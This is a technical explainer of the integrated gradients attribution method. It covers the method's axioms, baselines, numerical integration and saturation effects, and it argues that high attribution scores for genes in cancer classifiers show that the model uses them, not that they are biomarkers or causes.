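# Integrated gradients: axioms, baselines, paths and the search for biomarkers

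## Attribution, biomarkers and three different claims

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It gives each input feature a score, called its attribution, for how much that feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to networks that handle images, text and chemical structures. Biologists have since trained networks to distinguish cancers by the activity of thousands of genes, computed the attributions, and proposed the genes with the highest scores as biomarkers, meaning measurable signs of a disease. Whether the scores justify this depends on what they measure and on what counts as a biomarker.

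### Classifiers and gradients

A trained classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class. A final step usually converts these scores into probabilities. In a cancer classifier, each $x_i$ might be the activity of one gene in a tumour sample, and the classes might be types of cancer. During training, software runs the network on samples whose class is known and adjusts its parameters in small steps to reduce the error. The parameters then stay fixed. Nobody writes a rule for any particular gene during this process, or can find one by reading the parameters of a large network.

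The gradient of a single output $F$ is easy to compute. It is the list of $n$ partial derivatives $\partial F / \partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which $F$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and every other input stays fixed.

A rate of change differs from a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, whatever the sums. If the investor puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the first yields 10,500 and the second only 1,000. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest the next coin, but explaining where the capital came from requires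 multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested.

In a linear model, that multiplication gives each feature's contribution. It is less reliable in a neural network, because the gradient varies between inputs and can fall to zero where the function has levelled off, even if the feature greatly raised the output before that point. IG therefore averages the gradient along a straight line of inputs ending at the actual one, then multiplies the average by how far the feature moved along that line.

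### Attribution needs something to compare with

That line starts at a baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues include in their definition of attribution. Given a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$, an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. They justify the baseline by pointing to how people ordinarily assign blame. Someone who says that ice caused a crash is comparing the crash with what would have happened on the same road without ice. For a network, the analyst has to choose numbers that represent the absence of the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image for networks that recognise objects.

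The investment example also had a baseline, zero money in each account, which was too obvious to need mentioning. Gene activity has no equally obvious baseline. Analysts commonly rescale each gene's activity so that zero is its average over the samples. With a baseline of zeros, each gene's score then measures how the tumour's departure from that average affected the output. Choosing a different baseline changes what the scores measure and can change their values.

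Four other attribution methods recur in the literature on IG. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient at the actual input, with no averaging. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but divides up the difference between the network's activations on the input and on a reference input. Shapley values come from coalitional game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

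### Gene expression data

A cell copies, or transcribes, its genes from DNA into RNA and translates the RNA into proteins, which do most of the cell's chemical work. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA the cell makes from it. Sequencing machines can count the RNA from nearly all genes in a sample at once, so researchers can describe each tumour as a row of tens of thousands of numbers.

Much of the work on IG and cancer uses one public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the National Human Genome Research Institute began in 2006. According to NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*, the collection covers more than 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 types of cancer. TCGA matched the normal samples to tumours by body part, but usually not by person, so a difference in RNA between tumour and normal tissue can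 partly reflect differences between people.

The datasets have many more inputs than patients, which means that a great many different functions can fit the same training data. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, used 9,680 TCGA samples and 16,335 genes. That is a large study, but its rarest cancer type had 36 samples. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, compared ductal with lobular tumours using 461 samples, with 59,427 features before filtering from the RNA measurements alone.

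The columns are also correlated. Some genes code for transcription factors, which are proteins that regulate the expression of other genes, and the expression of genes in the same biochemical pathway tends to rise and fall together. Raskutti and colleagues kept only the 300 most variable measurements of RNA, microRNA and protein, and found each measurement's strongest correlation with any other. The median of these correlations was 0.72. A classifier trained on such data seldom needs any one gene, since a correlated gene provides much of the same information.

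### What counts as a biomarker

The US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health maintain a joint glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). It defines a biomarker as "a defined characteristic that is measured as an indicator" of normal biological processes, disease processes, or responses to an exposure or treatment. It lists seven categories: susceptibility or risk, diagnostic, monitoring, prognostic, predictive, response and safety. A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease, or identifies a patient's subtype. This category is closest to what a tumour classifier does, and the working group's examples include using gene expression profiles to sort patients with a type of lymphoma into subgroups.

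The definition doesn't require a biomarker to cause the disease. For example, the resource lists both the salt (chloride) content of sweat and certain mutations in the CFTR gene as diagnostic biomarkers for cystic fibrosis. Faulty CFTR genes cause the disease, while salty sweat is one of its effects and still makes a good test.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group asks for a diagnostic marker's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative) in the population where doctors intend to use the test. The population matters because a positive result is less reliable when few people have the disease. So a gene that helps distinguish 33 cancers in TCGA may be useless for detecting cancer in people who feel well.

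The working group recommends that a biomarker's description include its "biologic plausibility", a short account of the pathway that connects marker and disease, though this account can be modest. The sample entry for KIM-1, a protein in urine that signals kidney damage, records only that KIM-1 levels have risen in the presence of drug-induced injury.

### Three claims about one gene

*Anchor-driven Multi-modal Multi-scale Expert Selection for Survival Prediction* (2026) gives a typical example, using a survival model for glioma, a kind of brain tumour. It applies IG to the model's prediction for a high-risk patient and finds a strong positive score for SPP1, the gene that codes for the secreted protein osteopontin. The paper notes that earlier studies found SPP1 overexpressed in gliomas and linked it to tumour progression and poor survival. From this and similar cases, it concludes that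 the model captures meaningful biology.

A reader might take the score for SPP1 to support any of these:

1. The model uses SPP1. Its risk score depends on the value entered for that gene.
2. SPP1 is associated with the disease. Patients whose tumours express more of it tend to fare worse.
3. SPP1 takes part in causing the disease. Osteopontin helps the tumour along, and less of it would mean a slower tumour.

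Raskutti and colleagues make such claims exact by defining when each is false. A model $f$ does not use feature $j$ if some function of the remaining features gives the same output everywhere. Feature $j$ has no association with the outcome $Y$ if the two are statistically independent. It has no causal effect if $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x_j))$ is the same for every value $x_j$, where "do" means setting the value rather than observing it. They also define a stricter kind of association, which holds only if the feature carries information about the outcome beyond what all the other features provide. This requirement makes a large difference when genes are correlated.

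The model alone is enough to show that it uses SPP1. One can change the SPP1 value, hold the other inputs fixed and see whether the risk score changes. IG supplies evidence of this kind, since its scores depend only on the function, the input and the baseline. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a gene's score is exactly zero if the function ignores the gene all along the line from baseline to input, so a genuinely nonzero score establishes that the model depends on the gene. A zero score does not establish that the model ignores the gene, because positive and negative contributions along the line can cancel. But if the same network were trained on randomly shuffled patient outcomes, IG would still produce a ranked list of genes, and every score would be correct about that network.

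The natural way to show an association is to measure SPP1 in patients whose data were not used in training and compare their outcomes, which requires no neural network. High accuracy on new patients helps a little, because it shows that the inputs together carry information about the outcome, but it does not show which inputs do. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that one can learn about the world by interpreting a model, provided the interpretation method samples feature values that are realistic given the other features. IG does not do this, and even for methods that do, the paper supports only conclusions about association unless one adds further assumptions.

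Showing that a feature causes an outcome requires an intervention, or assumptions strong enough to replace one. Raskutti and colleagues prove that having no association is equivalent to having no causal effect when the feature's value is assigned at random, as in a randomised trial. These patients' SPP1 levels were not assigned at random. The nearest laboratory equivalent is to knock down the gene in tumour cells or animals and see whether growth slows, but a positive result would still not show how much the gene matters in patients.

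In practice, some of these claims can be true while others are false. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, a hidden factor drives both the outcome and the measured features. The features predict the outcome and the prediction function uses them, but changing them would not change the outcome. SPP1 could be like this. If aggressive gliomas attracted immune cells, and those cells made the osteopontin, its level would indicate how dangerous the tumor was without making it more dangerous.

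A gene can also be strongly associated with a disease and receive no attribution. If two genes have identical values in the data and the model uses only one, the other scores zero. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, note that existing gradient-based methods tend to rank a target gene above the transcription factor that regulates it. Their variant of IG passes attribution back to the regulator, but the user must first supply the causal knowledge as a graph of which gene acts on which. A model can also rely on a gene that has no association with the disease, because the gene helps it subtract noise from the values of other genes.

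In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) took real expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a sparse linear model and ranked the genes by two versions of the Shapley value. One version breaks the correlations between genes and credits only what the model uses. The other keeps the correlations and spreads credit over genes that vary together, and it recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the ranking. In a linear model, the first version gives a gene its coefficient times its difference from the average, which is what IG gives when the baseline is the average. So on this task, the version that described the model more faithfully was worse at identifying the genes behind the response. The gap was partly due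 to the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues switched to a penalty that lets a linear model share weight among correlated genes, the model itself spread the credit.

Published work often treats support for one claim as support for another. Bontonou and colleagues observe that researchers frequently interpret the features behind a prediction as pointing to the cause of the condition. More often, papers make a weaker inference by appealing to earlier literature. *Knowledge Graph Modulated Deep Learning for Limited-Sample Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) reports high IG scores for three genes in a classifier that separates cancer patients from healthy people by RNA in the blood, and calls the result biologically consistent with the genes' known roles. One of them, KRT19, is a standard marker of epithelial cells that laboratories use to detect tumour cells in the bloodstream. That is a good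 reason to expect an association, but it has no bearing on cause, and it was known before anyone computed an attribution. Agreement with earlier literature is easy to find for such heavily studied genes, so it does little to test the method.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that an unobserved cause may explain any association a model has learned, but allows that interpreting models might generate hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment. On that view, a high score for SPP1 is still a reason to consider the knock-down experiment. The strength of that reason depends on how often such scores identify the right genes.

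## Computing integrated gradients

### When the gradient is zero

Many neural networks contain thousands of copies of a simple function called the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use a single ReLU to show how the gradient can fail as an explanation. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

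with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Below $x = 1$ the function equals $x$, and from there on it stays at 1. The output therefore rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and $x$ must be responsible for the whole rise, since there is no other feature. But the function is flat at $x = 2$. Its gradient there is 0, and multiplying that gradient by the input still gives 0.

IG averages the gradient over all points between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of that interval and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the full increase in the output.

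For a function $F$ of many features, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line from baseline to input. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every gene is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value. The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line.

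The factor in front is how far the feature moved from its baseline, so a feature at its baseline value scores zero, however sensitive the model is to it. For this reason, *Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) also reports the average gradient without the factor. Nelson's model uses gut bacteria to distinguish people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people, and the average gradient identifies species that are scarce in a sample but to which the model is very sensitive. Unlike the full IG scores, these averages do not satisfy completeness, the property that scores add up to the change in output.

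### Two genes

Suppose a model predicts the probability of a disease from the activity of two genes, $a$ and $b$:

$$F(a, b) = \sigma(2a + b - 3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(2, 1)$, the sum inside the sigmoid rises from $-3$ to $2$ and the probability from 0.047 to 0.881. IG has to divide the difference, 0.833, between the two genes.

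At position $\alpha$ the genes have the values $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so the sum is $5\alpha - 3$. The derivative of $F$ is $2\sigma'(5\alpha - 3)$ for gene $a$ and half that for gene $b$. The average of $\sigma'(5\alpha - 3)$ along the line is $(\sigma(2) - \sigma(-3))/5 \approx 0.1667$. Gene $a$ scores $2 \times 2 \times 0.1667 \approx 0.667$ and gene $b$ scores $1 \times 1 \times 0.1667 \approx 0.167$, which add up to the rise of 0.833. Multiplying each gene's value by the gradient at the input alone would give 0.420 and 0.105, which add up to less than two thirds of the rise.

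This model is a binary logistic regression, and the calculation works the same way for any number of genes. If gene $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $z$ and $z'$ are the sums inside the sigmoid at the input and at the baseline, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i') \times \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')}{z - z'} .$$

The fraction is positive and the same for every gene. Within one sample, IG therefore ranks genes by weight times distance from the baseline. This ranking doesn't require computing an integral. The fraction varies between samples, which matters when an analyst averages scores over many tumours.

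Ranking genes by weight alone can give a different order from ranking them by IG score. *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2024) used both rankings for its logistic regressions, after rescaling the genes so that the weights were comparable. A weight is the same for every patient, but an IG score depends on the tumour. If the baseline is the average tumour, a gene with weight 0.5 and activity three standard deviations above average outranks a gene with weight 1 and activity one standard deviation above average, and a gene with a very large weight scores zero in a tumour where its activity is average.

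### Approximating the integral

A deep network rarely allows such an exact solution, so software adds up gradients at a finite number of points. With $m$ equal steps, the recipe of Sundararajan and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Each step takes one run of the network forwards and one backwards. The backward run produces the derivatives for all features at once, so 16,000 genes need no more runs than two. Five steps in the two-gene example look like this:

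| Step | $(a, b)$ | Sum inside the sigmoid | Gradient for $a$ | Gradient for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | −2 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | −1 | 0.393 | 0.197 |
| 3 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.393 | 0.197 |
| 5 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2 | 0.210 | 0.105 |

The average gradients are 0.341 and 0.171. Multiplying them by the distances 2 and 1 gives scores of 0.683 and 0.171, which total 0.853 instead of 0.833. With 50 steps the total is 0.836.

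The analyst can detect this error without knowing the exact integral, because the exact scores must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which can be computed with two runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%. They advise developers to always check the total and add steps if it is off. They say their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the network is highly nonlinear. Later papers often use the same number of steps for all samples. *RGE-GCN* (2025), which detects cancer from RNA measurements, uses 50, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 for images.

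The placement of the points matters as well as their number. The recipe above takes the gradient at the end of each step. Taking it in the middle instead gives 0.838 for the two genes, again with five steps. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights, gives 0.833 with five points. Captum, a software library for the PyTorch framework, uses this method by default, with 50 points. The library's reference page, *Integrated Gradients*, also describes an optional "convergence delta" for each sample, which is the gap between the total of the computed scores and the difference in output. The delta is in the units of the output, so 0.02 is minor if the output rose by 0.83 but serious if it rose by 0.03.

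These refinements work best on smooth functions, as *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out for the midpoint rule. In a ReLU network the gradient can jump. For example, five equal steps from 0 to 2 on $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ evaluate the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) addresses such problems by measuring, on 200 images, how quickly the gradient changes along the line. It then chooses the points that minimise a bound on the error and reuses them for the other images.

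The scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. An example is $f(a) - f(b)$, with $f$ as before, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(2, 2)$. The output is 0 at both ends, and the exact scores are 1 and −1. A single step uses only the gradient at the input, which is zero for both features, so it gives both a score of 0. These wrong scores still add up to the correct total. With thousands of genes, errors can cancel in many more ways.

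A stable ranking is poor evidence that the sizes of the scores are right, because the ranking can settle long before the total does. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, used a relative of IG that averages over randomly sampled points to find which words affected a language model's uncertainty about a medical question. In four test cases with a baseline of zeros, taking more samples left the order of the words almost unchanged (a median rank correlation of 0.98), yet the total missed the true difference in uncertainty by a median of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

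The same integral can score a network's internal units. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends it to whole chains of units from input to output. *IG-Lens* (2026) applies the integral between the layers of a transformer and uses the observed change in output at each step instead of the gradient, so the total is exact even with few steps.

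### Logit or probability

The analyst also has to choose which output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ as a number between 0 and 1, and in their image examples it is the probability of the predicted class. In biology, Bontonou and colleagues use the probability of a class, *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) uses the logit of the predicted class, and Nelson uses the disease logit minus the healthy logit.

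With several classes, the step from logits $z_1, \ldots, z_C$ to probabilities is usually the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of a class's probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right).$$

A gene thus raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than it raises the others on average. A gene that raises the logits of all 33 cancers in TCGA equally would get a positive score on the logit and zero on the probability. The probability is the more natural output for explaining why the model chose one cancer rather than another. Nelson's difference between two logits also compares classes, without the flattening that softmax adds.

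The choice between attributing a class's logit and its probability matters even for logistic regression once there are more than two classes. For the logit, a feature's score is exactly its weight times its difference from the baseline. For the probability, the score also depends on the weights of the other classes, whose influence changes along the line from the baseline to the input. Bontonou and colleagues described IG on their 33-class logistic regression as reflecting weight times feature value, which is only approximately true for the softmax output they used.

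Papers disagree on whether logits or probabilities give better scores. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses logits because they avoid saturation, where the output levels off. Kim and colleagues use probabilities for the same reason, arguing that a saturated logit has tiny or unstable gradients. They tested the choice on their own variant of IG, measuring how well the scores predict the effect of adding and removing pixels. Switching to the logit lowered the result in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average from a mean of 0.405. However, such tests usually track the class probability, which would favour scores computed on the probability.

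### Flat stretches of the line

Saturation can make the numerical estimate of IG inaccurate, even when IG avoids the zero score of the first example. If both genes in the two-gene model were four times as active, the sum inside the sigmoid would run from −3 to 17, and 90% of the rise in probability would happen in the first 26% of the line. Five equal steps would put only one point in that part, and the total would be 0.81 instead of 0.95.

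More steps fix that error, but in deep networks the flat stretch can also affect the exact scores. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied three networks that classify photographs, with the logit as the output. They split each line where the output had completed 90% of its rise and computed the scores from the two parts separately. For Inception-v3, the split came on average 28% of the way along. The remaining 72% of the line accounted for a tenth of the change in output, but its scores were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the first part.

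This is possible because, in the flat part, large positive scores for some pixels cancel large negative scores for others, so the total hardly changes. The final IG scores therefore resembled those from the flat part (a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) more than those from the part where the output rose (0.63). Using the probability would help in some cases. As Miglani and colleagues note, softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. But if the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24, which is close to its maximum and hardly reduces the flat part's share.

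Miglani and colleagues then removed pixels in order of their scores to see which scores best predicted the effect on the output. In all three networks, scores from the rising part did better than full IG, which did better than scores from the flat part. Scores from the rising part were also less sensitive to small amounts of noise in the image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise separates a "decision region" from a saturated one, and shows an image for which the gradient at $\alpha = 0.02$ appears to explain the prediction well by itself.

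However, leaving out the flat part changes what the scores explain. Scores from the first 28% of the line are exactly the IG scores of a faint version of the photograph, 28% of the way from the baseline to the original. For a tumour, they would explain the prediction for an imaginary sample in which every gene's value was only 28% of the way from its baseline to its measured value. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the line before relying on the scores. This requires almost no extra computation, because computing IG already involves running the network at those points.

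## The axioms and what they guarantee

Miglani and colleagues judged attribution scores by removing pixels and recording the effect on the output. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had considered a similar test, in which a large drop in the output after altering the highest-scoring pixels is evidence that the scores were right. They found it unreliable because an altered photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

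They also considered measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted parts of the leaf. This lowers the score, but the highlighting may be correct, since a network can use the leaf to recognise the butterfly.

A bad result in such tests could come from unnatural inputs, a flawed model or a flawed attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated these causes. They therefore set out axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, and designed IG to satisfy them. They claimed only that this approach rules out artefacts of the method, not those of the data or the network.

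### Six axioms

Under Sensitivity (a), if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom, as the flat stretch of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ showed.

Sensitivity (b), also known as the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the function's output. If $F(a, b) = a^2$, gene $b$ must score zero, however active it is.

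Completeness requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If a model predicts a risk of 0.9 for a tumour and 0.2 for the baseline, the scores of all the genes must total 0.7.

Linearity requires a feature's score in a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of its scores in the individual models. If gene $a$ scores 0.6 in one network and 0.2 in another, it must score 0.4 in the model that averages their outputs. This holds only if the averaged outputs are the ones the scores explain. Averaging two networks' logits and then converting the result to a probability does not average their probabilities.

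Symmetry preservation applies to two features, $a$ and $b$, that can be swapped without ever changing the output. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. An example is $F(a, b) = ab$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The two features stay equal along the straight line from baseline to input, so IG gives each of them 0.5. A path that raises $a$ first and then $b$ violates the axiom. Raising $a$ has no effect while $b$ is zero, so $b$ gets the whole score of 1.

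Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that training may arrive at any of them, depending on the random starting values. They consider it undesirable for the scores to differ as a result. IG satisfies this axiom because it uses only the gradients of the function.

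### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness works for any path method. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The method gives feature $i$ the score

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\gamma_i'(\alpha)$ is the rate at which the feature moves along the path. On the straight line this rate is always $x_i - x_i'$, which gives the formula for IG. Adding up the scores of all the features gives

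$$\int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\gamma(\alpha))\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

The first step is the chain rule, and the second is the fundamental theorem of calculus. Together they make up the fundamental theorem for line integrals.

The gradient has to exist at almost every point of the path, an assumption that Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) make explicit in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. A ReLU network has kinks where there is no gradient, but a line usually crosses them at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. An exception is $\max(a, b)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, where the whole line runs along the kink. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, so the scores for $a$ and $b$ are 0 and 1 if the network computes the maximum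 as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, but 1 and 0 if it uses $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$. Each pair has the correct sum, but the scores violate symmetry preservation and implementation invariance. Exact ties are rare in continuous measurements.

Sundararajan and colleagues also stated that completeness implies sensitivity (a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is true for IG and for any path method whose path is monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction along it. On such a path, a feature with the same value at both ends cannot change, so it scores zero. If only one feature differs between the ends, its score must therefore equal the entire change in output, by completeness.

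Completeness may not imply sensitivity (a) when a feature's value reverses direction along the path. Suppose gene $a$ raises a risk score unless gene $b$ is active, with $F(a, b) = a(1 - b)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 0)$. A path could raise $b$ to 1, then raise $a$ to 1, then lower $b$ back to 0. The output stays at 0 until the last step, when it rises to 1. Gene $b$ therefore gets a score of 1 and gene $a$ gets 0, although only $a$ differs between the baseline and the input. The scores are complete, but they violate sensitivity (a).

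### Two networks that compute the same function

DeepLIFT and LRP both satisfy sensitivity (a), according to Sundararajan and colleagues, but not implementation invariance. The counterexample uses two small networks:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks always give the same output. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If $x_1$ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks return 0.

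With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(3, 1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. The point at position $\alpha$ on the straight line from baseline to input is $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Both networks return 0 on the first half of the line and $2\alpha - 1$ on the second half, where the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The average gradients along the line are therefore 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying them by the distances 3 and 1 gives IG scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

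DeepLIFT replaces the gradient of each unit with a ratio: the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the value that enters it. In $f$, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, while its output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0.5, so the contributions of 3 and −1 that reach this unit become 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner ReLU has already absorbed the subtraction of 1. The value entering the outer unit goes from 0 to 1, the ratio is 1, and the contributions of 2 and −1 pass through unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues report the same difference for LRP:

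| Method | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $f$ | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

All these scores add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. The problem arises because the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of the intermediate steps, does not generally hold for ratios of finite changes.

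The network $f$ also shows how two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, violate sensitivity (a). For a fixed $x_1$ above 1, the output falls steadily as $x_2$ rises from 0 to $x_1 - 1$. Both methods still give $x_2$ a score of zero, because they discard negative signals when backpropagating through a ReLU.

### What the axioms leave out

The six axioms do not involve the training data, the labels or the process that produced them, so a method can satisfy every axiom and still give a high score to a gene unrelated to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG among the methods that give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which help a model remove noise but have no statistical association with the outcome.

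A causal reading also needs assumptions from outside the axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that causal reasoning with the version of the Shapley value that sets features to baseline values implicitly assumes that one can change each feature independently of the others. Genes often violate this assumption, since knocking down a transcription factor also changes the expression of the genes it regulates.

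Implementation invariance guarantees identical attributions only for networks that give the same output for every possible input. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained models on the same data from different random starting points and found that their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study presents this as a problem in light of the axiom, noting that all the models performed well. But equally accurate networks can agree on the data and differ on other inputs, so IG can satisfy the axiom and still give different scores each time someone retrains the model. The low correlation is a good reason for caution about using the scores to discover features, but it doesn't show that IG violates the axiom.

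The axioms also allow scores to depend on how an analyst codes the data. Suppose a model's output equals the activity of one gene, which is 5 in a tumour and 3 on average. With a baseline of zero, the gene scores 5. If the analyst first subtracts the average from the data and the network adds 3 back, the output is still 5, but with the same zero baseline the gene scores 2. Implementation invariance does not apply because the second network adds 3 to its input and is therefore a different function. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) proposed another axiom, input invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when the data are shifted and the network compensates for the shift. IG satisfies it if the analyst shifts the baseline along with the data.

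### The impossibility theorems

Suppose a network predicts a high risk for a patient, and IG gives one gene a large positive score. This score does not guarantee that the predicted risk would fall if the gene were slightly less active, even though that is a claim about the model alone.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that it may not. Their paper, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, covers all methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The results apply to three common tasks:

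- describing how the model responds to changes near the input;
- finding spurious features, which the model uses but should not;
- algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision, such as approval for a loan.

Two models of a single gene are enough to show the idea. With baseline 0 and input 2, compare

$$F(x) = x, \qquad G(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5).$$

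$F$ and $G$ both return 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so the gene's IG score is 2 for both functions. But $G$ rises to 3 at $x = 1.5$ and then falls. Lowering the gene's activity from 2 to 1.8 reduces the output of $F$ to 1.8 and raises the output of $G$ to 2.4.

Someone who sees only the score and the prediction cannot tell whether $F$ or $G$ produced them. Any rule that uses only these to decide whether lowering the gene would lower the risk must therefore answer yes with the same probability $p$ for both models. It is right with probability $p$ for $F$ and $1 - p$ for $G$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the answer were chosen by a coin flip.

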